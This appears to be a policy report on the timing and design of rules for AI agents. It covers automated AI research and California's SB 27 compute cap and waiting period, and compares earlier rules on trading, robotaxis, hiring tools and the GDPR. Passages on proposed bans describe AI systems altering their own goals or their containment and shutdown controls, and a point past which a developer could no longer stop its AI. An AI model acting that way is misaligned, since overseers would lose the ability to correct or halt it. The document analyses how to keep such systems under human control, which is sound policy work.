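Mitchell and colleagues warn that testing reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people will learn to game whatever the employer measures. Regulators could reduce these problems by collecting results for whole teams and holding the firm responsible for poor results. A reviewer who misses an error could get a break or retraining instead of a reprimand.

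The pass mark should depend on what the rule is for. A 72-second check costs $1.20 at $60 an hour. If 1% of payments are wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of the errors, the check saves money when an error costs more than $400, compared with $500 for the earlier three-minute check. A hurried check can therefore save money while missing 70% of the errors. If lawmakers want to prevent irreversible harm, they need a much higher catch rate or a different kind of limit, such as a cap.

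### When the rule arrives after the skill has gone

The earlier estimate of $10,000 to recruit and train a clerk depends on a firm being able to hire people who know how to check invoices. If lawmakers wait several years, fewer people may have that skill, and those who do may be out of practice.

Even a modest loss of reviewers' skill could change the decision about when to regulate. In the two-year example, a rule costing $20 million a year prevented 80% of the harm, and acting now was better if a late rule would prevent less than 68%. If reviewers lost skill in the same proportion as the colonoscopy doctors, the late rule would prevent about 63%, so acting now would be better. But checking invoices is a different skill, and nobody has measured how fast it fades, so the actual loss could be smaller or larger.

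Firms can regain some of the lost skill by rehiring workers they replaced. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, describes senior staff who lost their jobs and returned as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that had replaced them. She cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that employers will rehire 30% of the workers they replace with AI by 2029. But these reviewers will eventually retire, and new staff who have only worked with agents may not learn the job well enough to replace them.

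Keeping reviewers in practice costs much less than full review. If each of the invoice firm's three clerks spent an hour a week checking invoices without AI, the firm would pay about $9,400 a year, compared with $360,000 for checking every invoice. Lawmakers could require this practice now, along with planted-error tests while experienced reviewers are still at work. Without early test results, a regulator who finds in 2029 that reviewers catch 30% of planted errors will not know whether they have lost their skill or were never any better.

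## Limiting the use of AI agents to build better AI

An inspector can test the clerks who check an invoice agent's payments, but outsiders have much less information when AI companies use agents to improve their own models. Automating AI research this way may also produce the next generation of agents sooner, leaving lawmakers less time to decide what to do.

### Why automated research is a separate timing problem

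Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away at the old pace of research, and a law needs two years to pass and take effect. Lawmakers can spend the first two years gathering evidence. If agents double the pace, the capability is only two years away, and if lawmakers wait for more evidence, the law will take effect after the capability arrives.

The evidence also arrives slowly and with parts missing. Anthropic gave METR unusual access between August and October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but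 not yet by a factor of 2", while calling a factor above 2 plausible in the private version of the same report.

Companies also use new models internally before announcing them, so an unannounced model can be helping to build the next one while the public is still evaluating the previous model.

### How much research agents do in late 2026

Most of METR's team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the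 estimated speedup falls to a factor of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Anthropic's staff feel a much larger effect. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Some arithmetic by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, helps to explain the difference. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were each adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then

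*researcher's output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5*

and eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Research also needs computing power to test ideas. Kwa borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*pace of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45*

With the same computing power, 2.8 times as much labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require 3.5 times as much labour. Kwa's own central estimate of the increase in a researcher's productivity is somewhat lower, at 2.5 times, because AI may write wordier code or code that isn't much needed.

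So far agents mostly help people do research, though Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind has credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

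### How soon agents could do all of it

Forecasts range from a few months to never. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one author's median date for a superhuman AI researcher as May 2027 and the others' as later that year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to "in the near future". Scientific American reported that in June his company called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable".

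Much of the disagreement is about what happens when labour becomes almost free. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI software is improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it is growing. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI research could lead to dramatically better ones within months, even with the same computing power, because each better system would do more research and produce a better one still. Forethought identifies two obstacles to this, which are that computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once and that training each new model can take months.

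Greenblatt's formula illustrates the first obstacle. It implies that a hundredfold increase in labour with the same computing power would speed up research by a factor of about 13. That would still be an enormous gain, but nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range. If experiments are harder to replace with clever thinking than the formula assumes, the gain will be much smaller.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks computing power already matters more than METR's 80% figure suggests. A company whose researchers become faster has reason to give them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half. This estimate strengthens the case for limiting computing power as well as the agents.

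### A cap on computing power for research

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including computing power and staff pay. They must also have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 computing operations.

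From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use only a fixed percentage of its computing power for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running research agents. The bill does not yet give the percentage. Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

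Greenblatt's formula implies that research would slow by about 27% if the cap forced a developer to halve its research computing, so a year's progress would take a little over 16 months. The true effect could be smaller, because the developer would drop its least promising experiments first. It could also be larger, because the agents that do much of the work run on the same computers.

A percentage cap does not stop research from growing. According to Kwa, computing power triples each year. At that rate, a developer that had to halve its research share would return to its previous amount of research computing in under eight months, though it would still have only half of what it would have had without the cap. The cap also favours companies with many customers. Under a 40% cap, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 of them for research, while a rival with 200,000 chips could use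 only 80,000.

### A waiting period for new models

SB 27's other main limit is a waiting period, which the bill's supporters call a deployment lag. After its last change to a frontier model, a developer would have to wait before using the model to automate frontier research or using the model's output to materially improve how it builds frontier models. The bill leaves the length of the wait blank. During the wait, the developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work.

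Amodei proposed the same thing a week earlier. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his suggestion of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for its own models, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the waiting period may get longer, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

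Häggström finds the offer "very nearly" beyond words. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by at most 84 days, even on his generous assumption that all progress stops during each wait. With 90-day waits, the maximum would be 540 days.

In practice, the company would go on doing research with its previous model. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *D* days delays progress by

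*D × (1 − 1/k)*

days, since the new model would have done the same work in *D/k* days.

| Effect of the new model on research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 3 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| Five times as fast | 11 days lost | 48 days lost | 72 days lost |

If each of Häggström's six generations made research 25% faster, Anthropic's waits would add about 17 days in total, not 84. But a waiting period has more effect as self-improvement becomes stronger, which is when lawmakers would most want it. Lifland and colleagues like SB 27's combination of a cap and a waiting period because the cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more effect after agents have taken over the work.

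SB 27 could discourage developers from fixing safety problems near the end of its waiting period. The period starts when the developer last changed the model, so retraining the model to fix a safety problem would presumably restart it. An exception for safety fixes would help, if an outside evaluator confirmed that the fix had not also made the model more capable.

### A ceiling on capability growth

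Unlike these two limits, which restrict what goes into research, a ceiling would restrict how much more capable models may become in a given period. From July 2027, SB 27 would let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of progress in other ways, or require developers to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety. The draft federal SAFE AI Act includes a similar power, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as Hashim and colleagues report. If research is running at twice its old pace, developers could make what used to be three years of progress in that time.

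Amodei would make the ceiling depend on safety. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A company that made its models safer could therefore continue. This is attractive in principle, but regulators would need a way to measure safety as well as capability.

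Even capability is hard to measure. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses "effective compute", the extra computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same capability without better algorithms. In its example of a threefold acceleration, effective compute grows as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That definition suits a forecast covering several years, but a regulator would have to judge a company's progress within months.

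Anthropic's results show how open to dispute such a measure would be. METR's main analysis found that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Under a legal ceiling of 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have been well within the limit or far above it, depending on the analysis. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap has good theoretical properties, but it needs a better measure than this one.

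### A minimum of human involvement

Lawmakers could also allow research at any speed, provided that people take part in it. Amodei describes AI's role in research as a spectrum. At one end are "mundane and unremarkable" jobs that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other, each model builds the next "without any human intervention and understanding", which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

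Reviewing every step would not be expensive for these companies. If agents ran 1,000 experiments a day and a person spent ten minutes on each, the company would need about 21 reviewers. But ten minutes may not be enough to understand an experiment that an agent designed, and the reviewers would have much the same reasons to stop reading as Claude Code's users.

It would be better to require human involvement at the few points where a mistake matters most. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. That might happen several times a year, so experts could spend weeks on each decision. An evaluator could then ask the responsible researchers to explain what had changed since the last model and why. If they could only repeat the agents' summary, their approval would not be worth having, because they would not understand what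 they had approved. Evaluators could also plant a flawed experiment to see whether the researchers notice it.

### A ban until safeguards exist

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, one of two federal proposals that go further, would outlaw recursive self-improvement. It would also forbid models that independently alter their basic goals or their containment and shutdown controls. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a summary that Khanna shared in September, reports that the ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Employees who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal penalties.

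Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems, and reports that Casar now calls a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a proposed state legislative package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

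The argument for a ban is that nobody knows how to make this research safe. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) backs the UN human rights chief's call to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. A ban also puts the burden of proof on the companies, because research stays stopped if officials can't decide whether to lift the ban, whereas it continues if they can't decide whether to extend a waiting period.

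The main problem with a temporary ban on AI self-improvement is that it could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Before the ban could end, Congress would have to create an agency, and the agency would have to write safeguards and agree that a company had met them. It might never agree if nobody can say what evidence would be enough. Self-improvement is also difficult to define. A broad definition would forbid the routine data filtering that Amodei mentions, while a narrow one might allow almost anything as long as an employee had some trivial role in it.

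### How companies could get round the limits

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms of it are unusually useful. Their main concern is that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new model below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models a company could use after waiting several months. The $1 billion test has a similar gap, because it counts only spending on models above the threshold. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

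Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which could encourage companies to improve their models in many small steps. Five successive improvements of 10% compound to 61%, yet a company might argue that none of them was significant.

Companies could also let others do the research. Under SB 27, a start-up could use a leading developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the computing power would not count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then buy the start-up, hire its staff or read its published results. A rule could treat research that a developer pays for as the developer's own, but stopping ideas from spreading would be much harder.

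Developers would largely control the measurement that the cap depends on. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose half of a company's hardware, by cost, scores a total of 100 units under the company's chosen method, and the other half scores 50. If the company does all its research on the second half, it can report that research takes 33% of its computing power instead of 50%. It could also label some research as safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably often makes it both safer and more useful.

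The bill doesn't require independent verification of these figures until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. The penalties might not deter companies either. The state's attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. At $1 million a day, breaking one rule for a year would cost $365 million, which a company spending billions on research might decide to pay.

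Most of these problems arise because large companies can move their work into exemptions that legislators meant for small companies and ordinary research. The easiest correction is probably to start verification earlier, because inspectors who can see where the work has gone can advise legislators on which exemptions to close.

### Too weak, too strong, or too late

Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Some critics doubt that the company wants to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June appeal was genuine. Anthropic has since given something up by delaying a training run for 14 days and moving staff to safety work, but the delay was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends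 for everyone.

Lifland and colleagues worry that SB 27 would bring "too little slowdown, too late". On their earliest forecast, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive a month after the limits begin. Even that start date is ambitious, because lawmakers would have less than three months to pass the bill once the legislature's session begins in earnest on 4 January. Congress could also override the law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* points to a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Amodei opposes broad federal limits on state law.

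Others fear that the rules would be too strict. A slower pace would postpone cures and other benefits, and foreign rivals might not slow down. SB 27 reduces the first problem by letting customers use a new model during the waiting period, so doctors and scientists would lose none of its benefits but would wait longer for the next one. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports some of the bill's provisions but is worried about capping a fraction of computing power.

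The bill's sponsors reply that companies will not slow down alone. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that Becker blames a "race dynamic" that leaves safety checks behind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside him, said that companies fail to adopt even basic safety practices because they will not risk falling behind. This collective action argument fits research agents well because each company's gain from faster research depends heavily on whether its rivals have it too.

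Mowshowitz accepts the risk of a badly made rule. He would not have endorsed SB 27 a year ago, because officials might have implemented it poorly or too aggressively, but he now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Lifland and colleagues hope that the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year for safety research and negotiating stronger agreements. Both arguments depend on expecting full automation soon. Someone who expects it to take ten years has much less reason to accept a rule whose most important numbers are blank.

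A waiting period is the easiest of these limits to defend without knowing which forecast is right. A 90-day wait would delay each generation by a few weeks if new models speed up research only slightly, and by most of three months if they speed it up greatly. A cap doesn't adjust in this way, and a ban has the greatest downside if the danger is still far away. But a wait that exempts smaller models would do little in either case, so legislators should cover those models before they debate the number of days.

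## How firms responded to earlier rules on automated systems

Nobody knows yet whether AI companies would exploit the gaps in a bill like SB 27. But stockbrokers, makers of self-driving cars, employers and app developers have had to follow rules on automated systems, and their responses fall into five groups. Some firms changed how they worked. Others complied nominally, meeting the wording of a rule while continuing the practice lawmakers wanted to change. Some relabelled what they did so that the rule no longer applied, some left the market, and a few found a better way to do what the rule required.

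### Automated trading and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Investigators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a program selling $4.1 billion of futures regardless of price. High-frequency traders already accounted for about half of American share trading, so any new rule would come long after mass adoption.

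The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed its market access rule in January 2010 because some brokers were letting customers trade in the brokers' names without any checks. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain risk controls, including limits that block faulty orders before they reach the market. The SEC adopted it that November, within six months of the May 2010 flash crash. The rule took effect in 2011, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The SEC could act that quickly partly because it already had a draft, which fits the lead-time argument for preparing early.

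In late July 2012 Knight Capital, a large broker, installed new code incorrectly. The code set off an old function that Knight had broken in 2005 and never removed. When the market opened on 1 August, Knight's software did not register when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it (Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them.

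Knight had reviewed its risk controls, but the SEC found that the review mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the software malfunctioned. This is nominal compliance, although Knight may have thought it was doing enough. None of the controls compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. At the average rate on 1 August, a limit of ten outgoing orders for each customer order would have stopped the software in under two seconds.

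The SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under the rule, and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Even without the fine, Knight had a very strong financial reason to prevent the accident, but it failed to. If a purchasing agent keeps repeating an order overnight, the firm using it bears the whole cost, but Knight's example suggests that the firm may not prepare for an error it has never seen.

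The SEC's findings on Knight come from a firm that had failed, so they do not show how many losses the rule prevented elsewhere. A British case gives some idea of how such controls perform. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of this. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning about the rest, which he was not required to read in full, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before he cancelled the order. The case favours limits that block an agent's action over warnings that a person can dismiss. Inspectors should also test limits by sending fake orders, since Knight's list of controls would have looked reassuring on paper.

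### Self-driving cars in California

California has required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014, when nearly all of them were prototypes. Companies also had to report their disengagements each year, meaning the times the software failed or the safety driver had to take over to avoid danger. The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement for every 206 miles in 2018 and one for every 18,050 miles in 2019. Baidu's software may have improved, but the company could also have chosen easier roads or counted fewer events, and regulators could not tell which from the totals. Lawmakers would have the same problem if they asked firms how often people had to correct the firms' AI agents.

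Uber started testing in San Francisco in December 2016 without a permit. It argued that the permit applied only to cars that could drive with nobody monitoring them, and compared its own to cars with driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot (The Christian Science Monitor, *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*). The permit cost $150, so the fee was unlikely to be the reason Uber didn't get one. About a week later, the state moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*).

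Uber then took the cars to Arizona. Fortune (2016) noted that Uber already had operations there, so it may have been planning the move anyway. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017. In 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

Relabelling worked better for Tesla, which told California that its Full Self-Driving software was driver assistance because the driver had to supervise it. Tesla therefore avoided reporting disengagements for its customers' cars. In June 2021 the federal road safety regulator closed part of this gap by ordering companies to report serious crashes in which either an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system was running in the 30 seconds before impact. By mid-May 2022 they had reported 130 crashes with automated driving and 392 with driver assistance, of which 273 involved Teslas. If the order had covered only cars that their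 makers called automated, it would have missed three-quarters of these crashes. The figures do not show which technology is safer, because companies did not report comparable mileage and Teslas detect their own crashes more reliably than many other cars.

The clearest example of real change followed an accident on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi dragged her 20 feet (Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks*, 2023). Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing an "unreasonable risk to public safety" (Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco*, 2023). The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, according to Motor Authority.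 Officials said they learned from another government agency, not Cruise, that the taxi had moved again after the collision.

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. California, however, had still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver in each. A regulator could likewise let a payment agent keep preparing payments but require a person to approve them.

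California has also had to update its early rules. Police had no good way to give a driverless car a traffic ticket. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice, which it must answer within 72 hours (Covington, 2026). The state adopted this change in April as part of a wider set of rules that also cover heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies now get permits in phases, with mileage thresholds for testing and deployment (S&P Global, *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets*).

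### New York City's hiring law

Of these rules, New York City's Local Law 144 is the most like a law on human review, because whether it applies depends on how much software influences a person's decision. Since July 2023, it has covered employers that rely entirely on a hiring tool's output, give that output more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a human judgement (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). These employers must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

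The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and go on using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

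The study cannot show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some did not use such tools and others could decide for themselves that the law did not cover them. Two employers with the same software could have different duties if one said its recruiters gave more weight to interviews. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of these were probably right, but the number would also be high if many employers had described their tools in a way that avoided the law. Another employer had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city, though it used them elsewhere.

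The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. An employer with a bad result may well prefer a city fine to publishing evidence that people could use to sue it for discrimination.

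More audits appeared later, but many revealed little. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting all 116 they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and including those applicants could often have pushed a tool's ratio below 0.8. Some employers replaced each year's audit with the next at the same web address, so nobody could follow the results over time.

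Even an accurate audit can miss discrimination if the law defines the audit too narrowly. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women were 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires. An audit of those totals alone would have found no significant problem. The study followed applicants through each stage and found five disparities. The shortlisting ratio for full-time jobs was 0.758.

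New York City was also slow to look for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the law's first two years. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. All 32 had already published audits (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*), so the city had checked the employers most likely to comply. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department.

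The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. That was probably the most important recommendation, because an applicant who never hears about a hiring tool has no reason to complain about it. A supplier that loses $5 on each invoice is similarly unlikely to complain.

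Fines of up to $1,500 a day also do little if firms don't expect to pay them. The invoice firm in the earlier example gained $12,000 a month, or $144,000 a year, by dropping a check that was worth making. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but the firm would still drop the check unless it thought it had at least a 26% chance of paying the full amount.

### Europe's data protection law and the app market

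The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in April 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018, when millions of apps were already in use. It restricts how companies use personal data and lets regulators fine them up to 4% of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%. The researchers attribute both changes to the GDPR, but they could not compare apps under the law with apps outside it, because apps from countries such as India and Japan disappeared at similar rates.

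Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused most of the disappearances. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and its store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues reply in effect that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely as other apps to disappear in the next quarter (30% against 16%). But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so either the GDPR or Google's removals could explain this pattern.

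The fall in new apps is better evidence, because it happened in Apple's store too. But Apple had begun rejecting apps built from commercial templates in 2017, which may explain part of the fall there. The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey leaves out developers who had quit the business.

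The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of use, so users lost little when they went. The new apps that were never released may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which suggests that the law discouraged some good ideas as well as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, or 13% if apps are closer substitutes. Neither estimate includes the value of better privacy. Privacy did improve somewhat. Weighted by use, the share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell from 57% to 47%, though it had already been declining.

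The GDPR also seems to have helped the largest companies, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest, including Google and Facebook, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A rule on agents could have the same effect if it made customers nervous about small suppliers, even if complying cost those suppliers little.

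Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, is probably more relevant to agents. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can therefore try to avoid the rule by adding a person to the process. Courts have begun to examine what that person does. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. These rulings narrowed this loophole, but came about five years after the law took effect. Article 22 also protects individuals, so it would not usually cover a wrong payment to another company.

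### Can rules make firms innovate?

Michael Porter, a business professor at Harvard, argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make firms more competitive. He and Claes van der Linde developed the idea in 1995, and economists now call it the Porter hypothesis. They argued that firms overlook ways to save money, and that a well-designed rule forces firms to look for them. One of their examples was Dutch flower growers, who faced strict limits on pesticides and fertiliser. The growers moved plants into greenhouses where water circulated in a closed system, which cut pollution and improved quality. Critics usually object that if there were many such savings, firms would have found them without the rules.

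There is more evidence that rules cause innovation than that they pay for themselves. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but did not obtain more patents. Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven countries and found that strict environmental rules led to more research. Some of the resulting innovation improved business performance, but not by enough to cover the cost of the rules.

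The kind of innovation a rule prompts depends on what the rule rewards. David Popp (2003) studied scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power station smoke. American rules once required new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed a fixed share of the gas, and inventors made the equipment cheaper but no more effective. After a 1990 law let plants trade permits to pollute, a plant could earn money by removing more of the gas, and inventors made scrubbers more effective.

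An approval requirement for agents would resemble the older scrubber rule, because firms would mainly look for cheaper ways to collect approvals. The requirement could also prevent useful inventions. If a law had required a person to approve every command, Anthropic could not have replaced approvals with auto mode, which blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A rule that required firms to stop, say, 80% of the errors planted by an independent body would let them use people, software or both.

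### Which rules lead to which response

| Response | Examples | Features of a rule that make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | Cruise stopped running driverless cars; new apps asked for less sensitive data | Officials can see results and quickly restrict the business |
| Nominal compliance | Knight's review of its controls; uninformative hiring audits | Firms must produce a document, and nobody tests what is in it |
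| Relabelling | Uber's and Tesla's "driver assistance"; probably some New York employers | The duty depends on how a firm describes its product or the people overseeing it |
| Exit | Uber's move to Arizona; an employer that dropped hiring tools in one city; apps withdrawn by German developers | Compliance costs a lot compared with a product's revenue, or firms can easily move somewhere without the rule |
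| Innovation | Better scrubbers after 1990 | Firms choose the method and gain by doing better than the minimum |

These patterns come from a few cases, and firms often respond in several ways at once. For example, Uber relabelled its cars, left California, and returned with a permit within four months.

If a law covers only agents acting "without human review", firms are most likely to respond by relabelling their agents as reviewed, since a firm could assign one clerk to thousands of payments. A law that lists actions is harder to avoid, but if it required a person to approve payments above $10,000, a firm could split a $15,000 invoice in two. Bank customers split cash transactions in this way to avoid American reporting rules, until Congress made it a crime in 1986. The rule should therefore add up all payments to the same supplier over a week or a month. Firms would have less reason to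 leave the market if the rule covered every agent that pays a local company's bills, wherever the agent runs.

### Did early rules work better than late ones?

Only California's permits clearly came before mass adoption. They gave officials the power to suspend Cruise within weeks, when few people depended on driverless taxis. But the permit definitions became outdated, and Tesla could sell driver assistance to the public without reporting disengagements. The SEC's market access rule, New York's hiring law and the GDPR all came after widespread adoption, and their results varied greatly. The SEC's rule had fairly clear requirements and a regulator that could investigate any broker. New York's law followed years of experience with hiring software but was still the weakest, mostly because employers decided whether it applied to them.

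The rules differ in so many other ways that these cases cannot isolate the effect of timing. The cases do suggest that waiting does not guarantee a better rule, and that an early rule will probably need several revisions.

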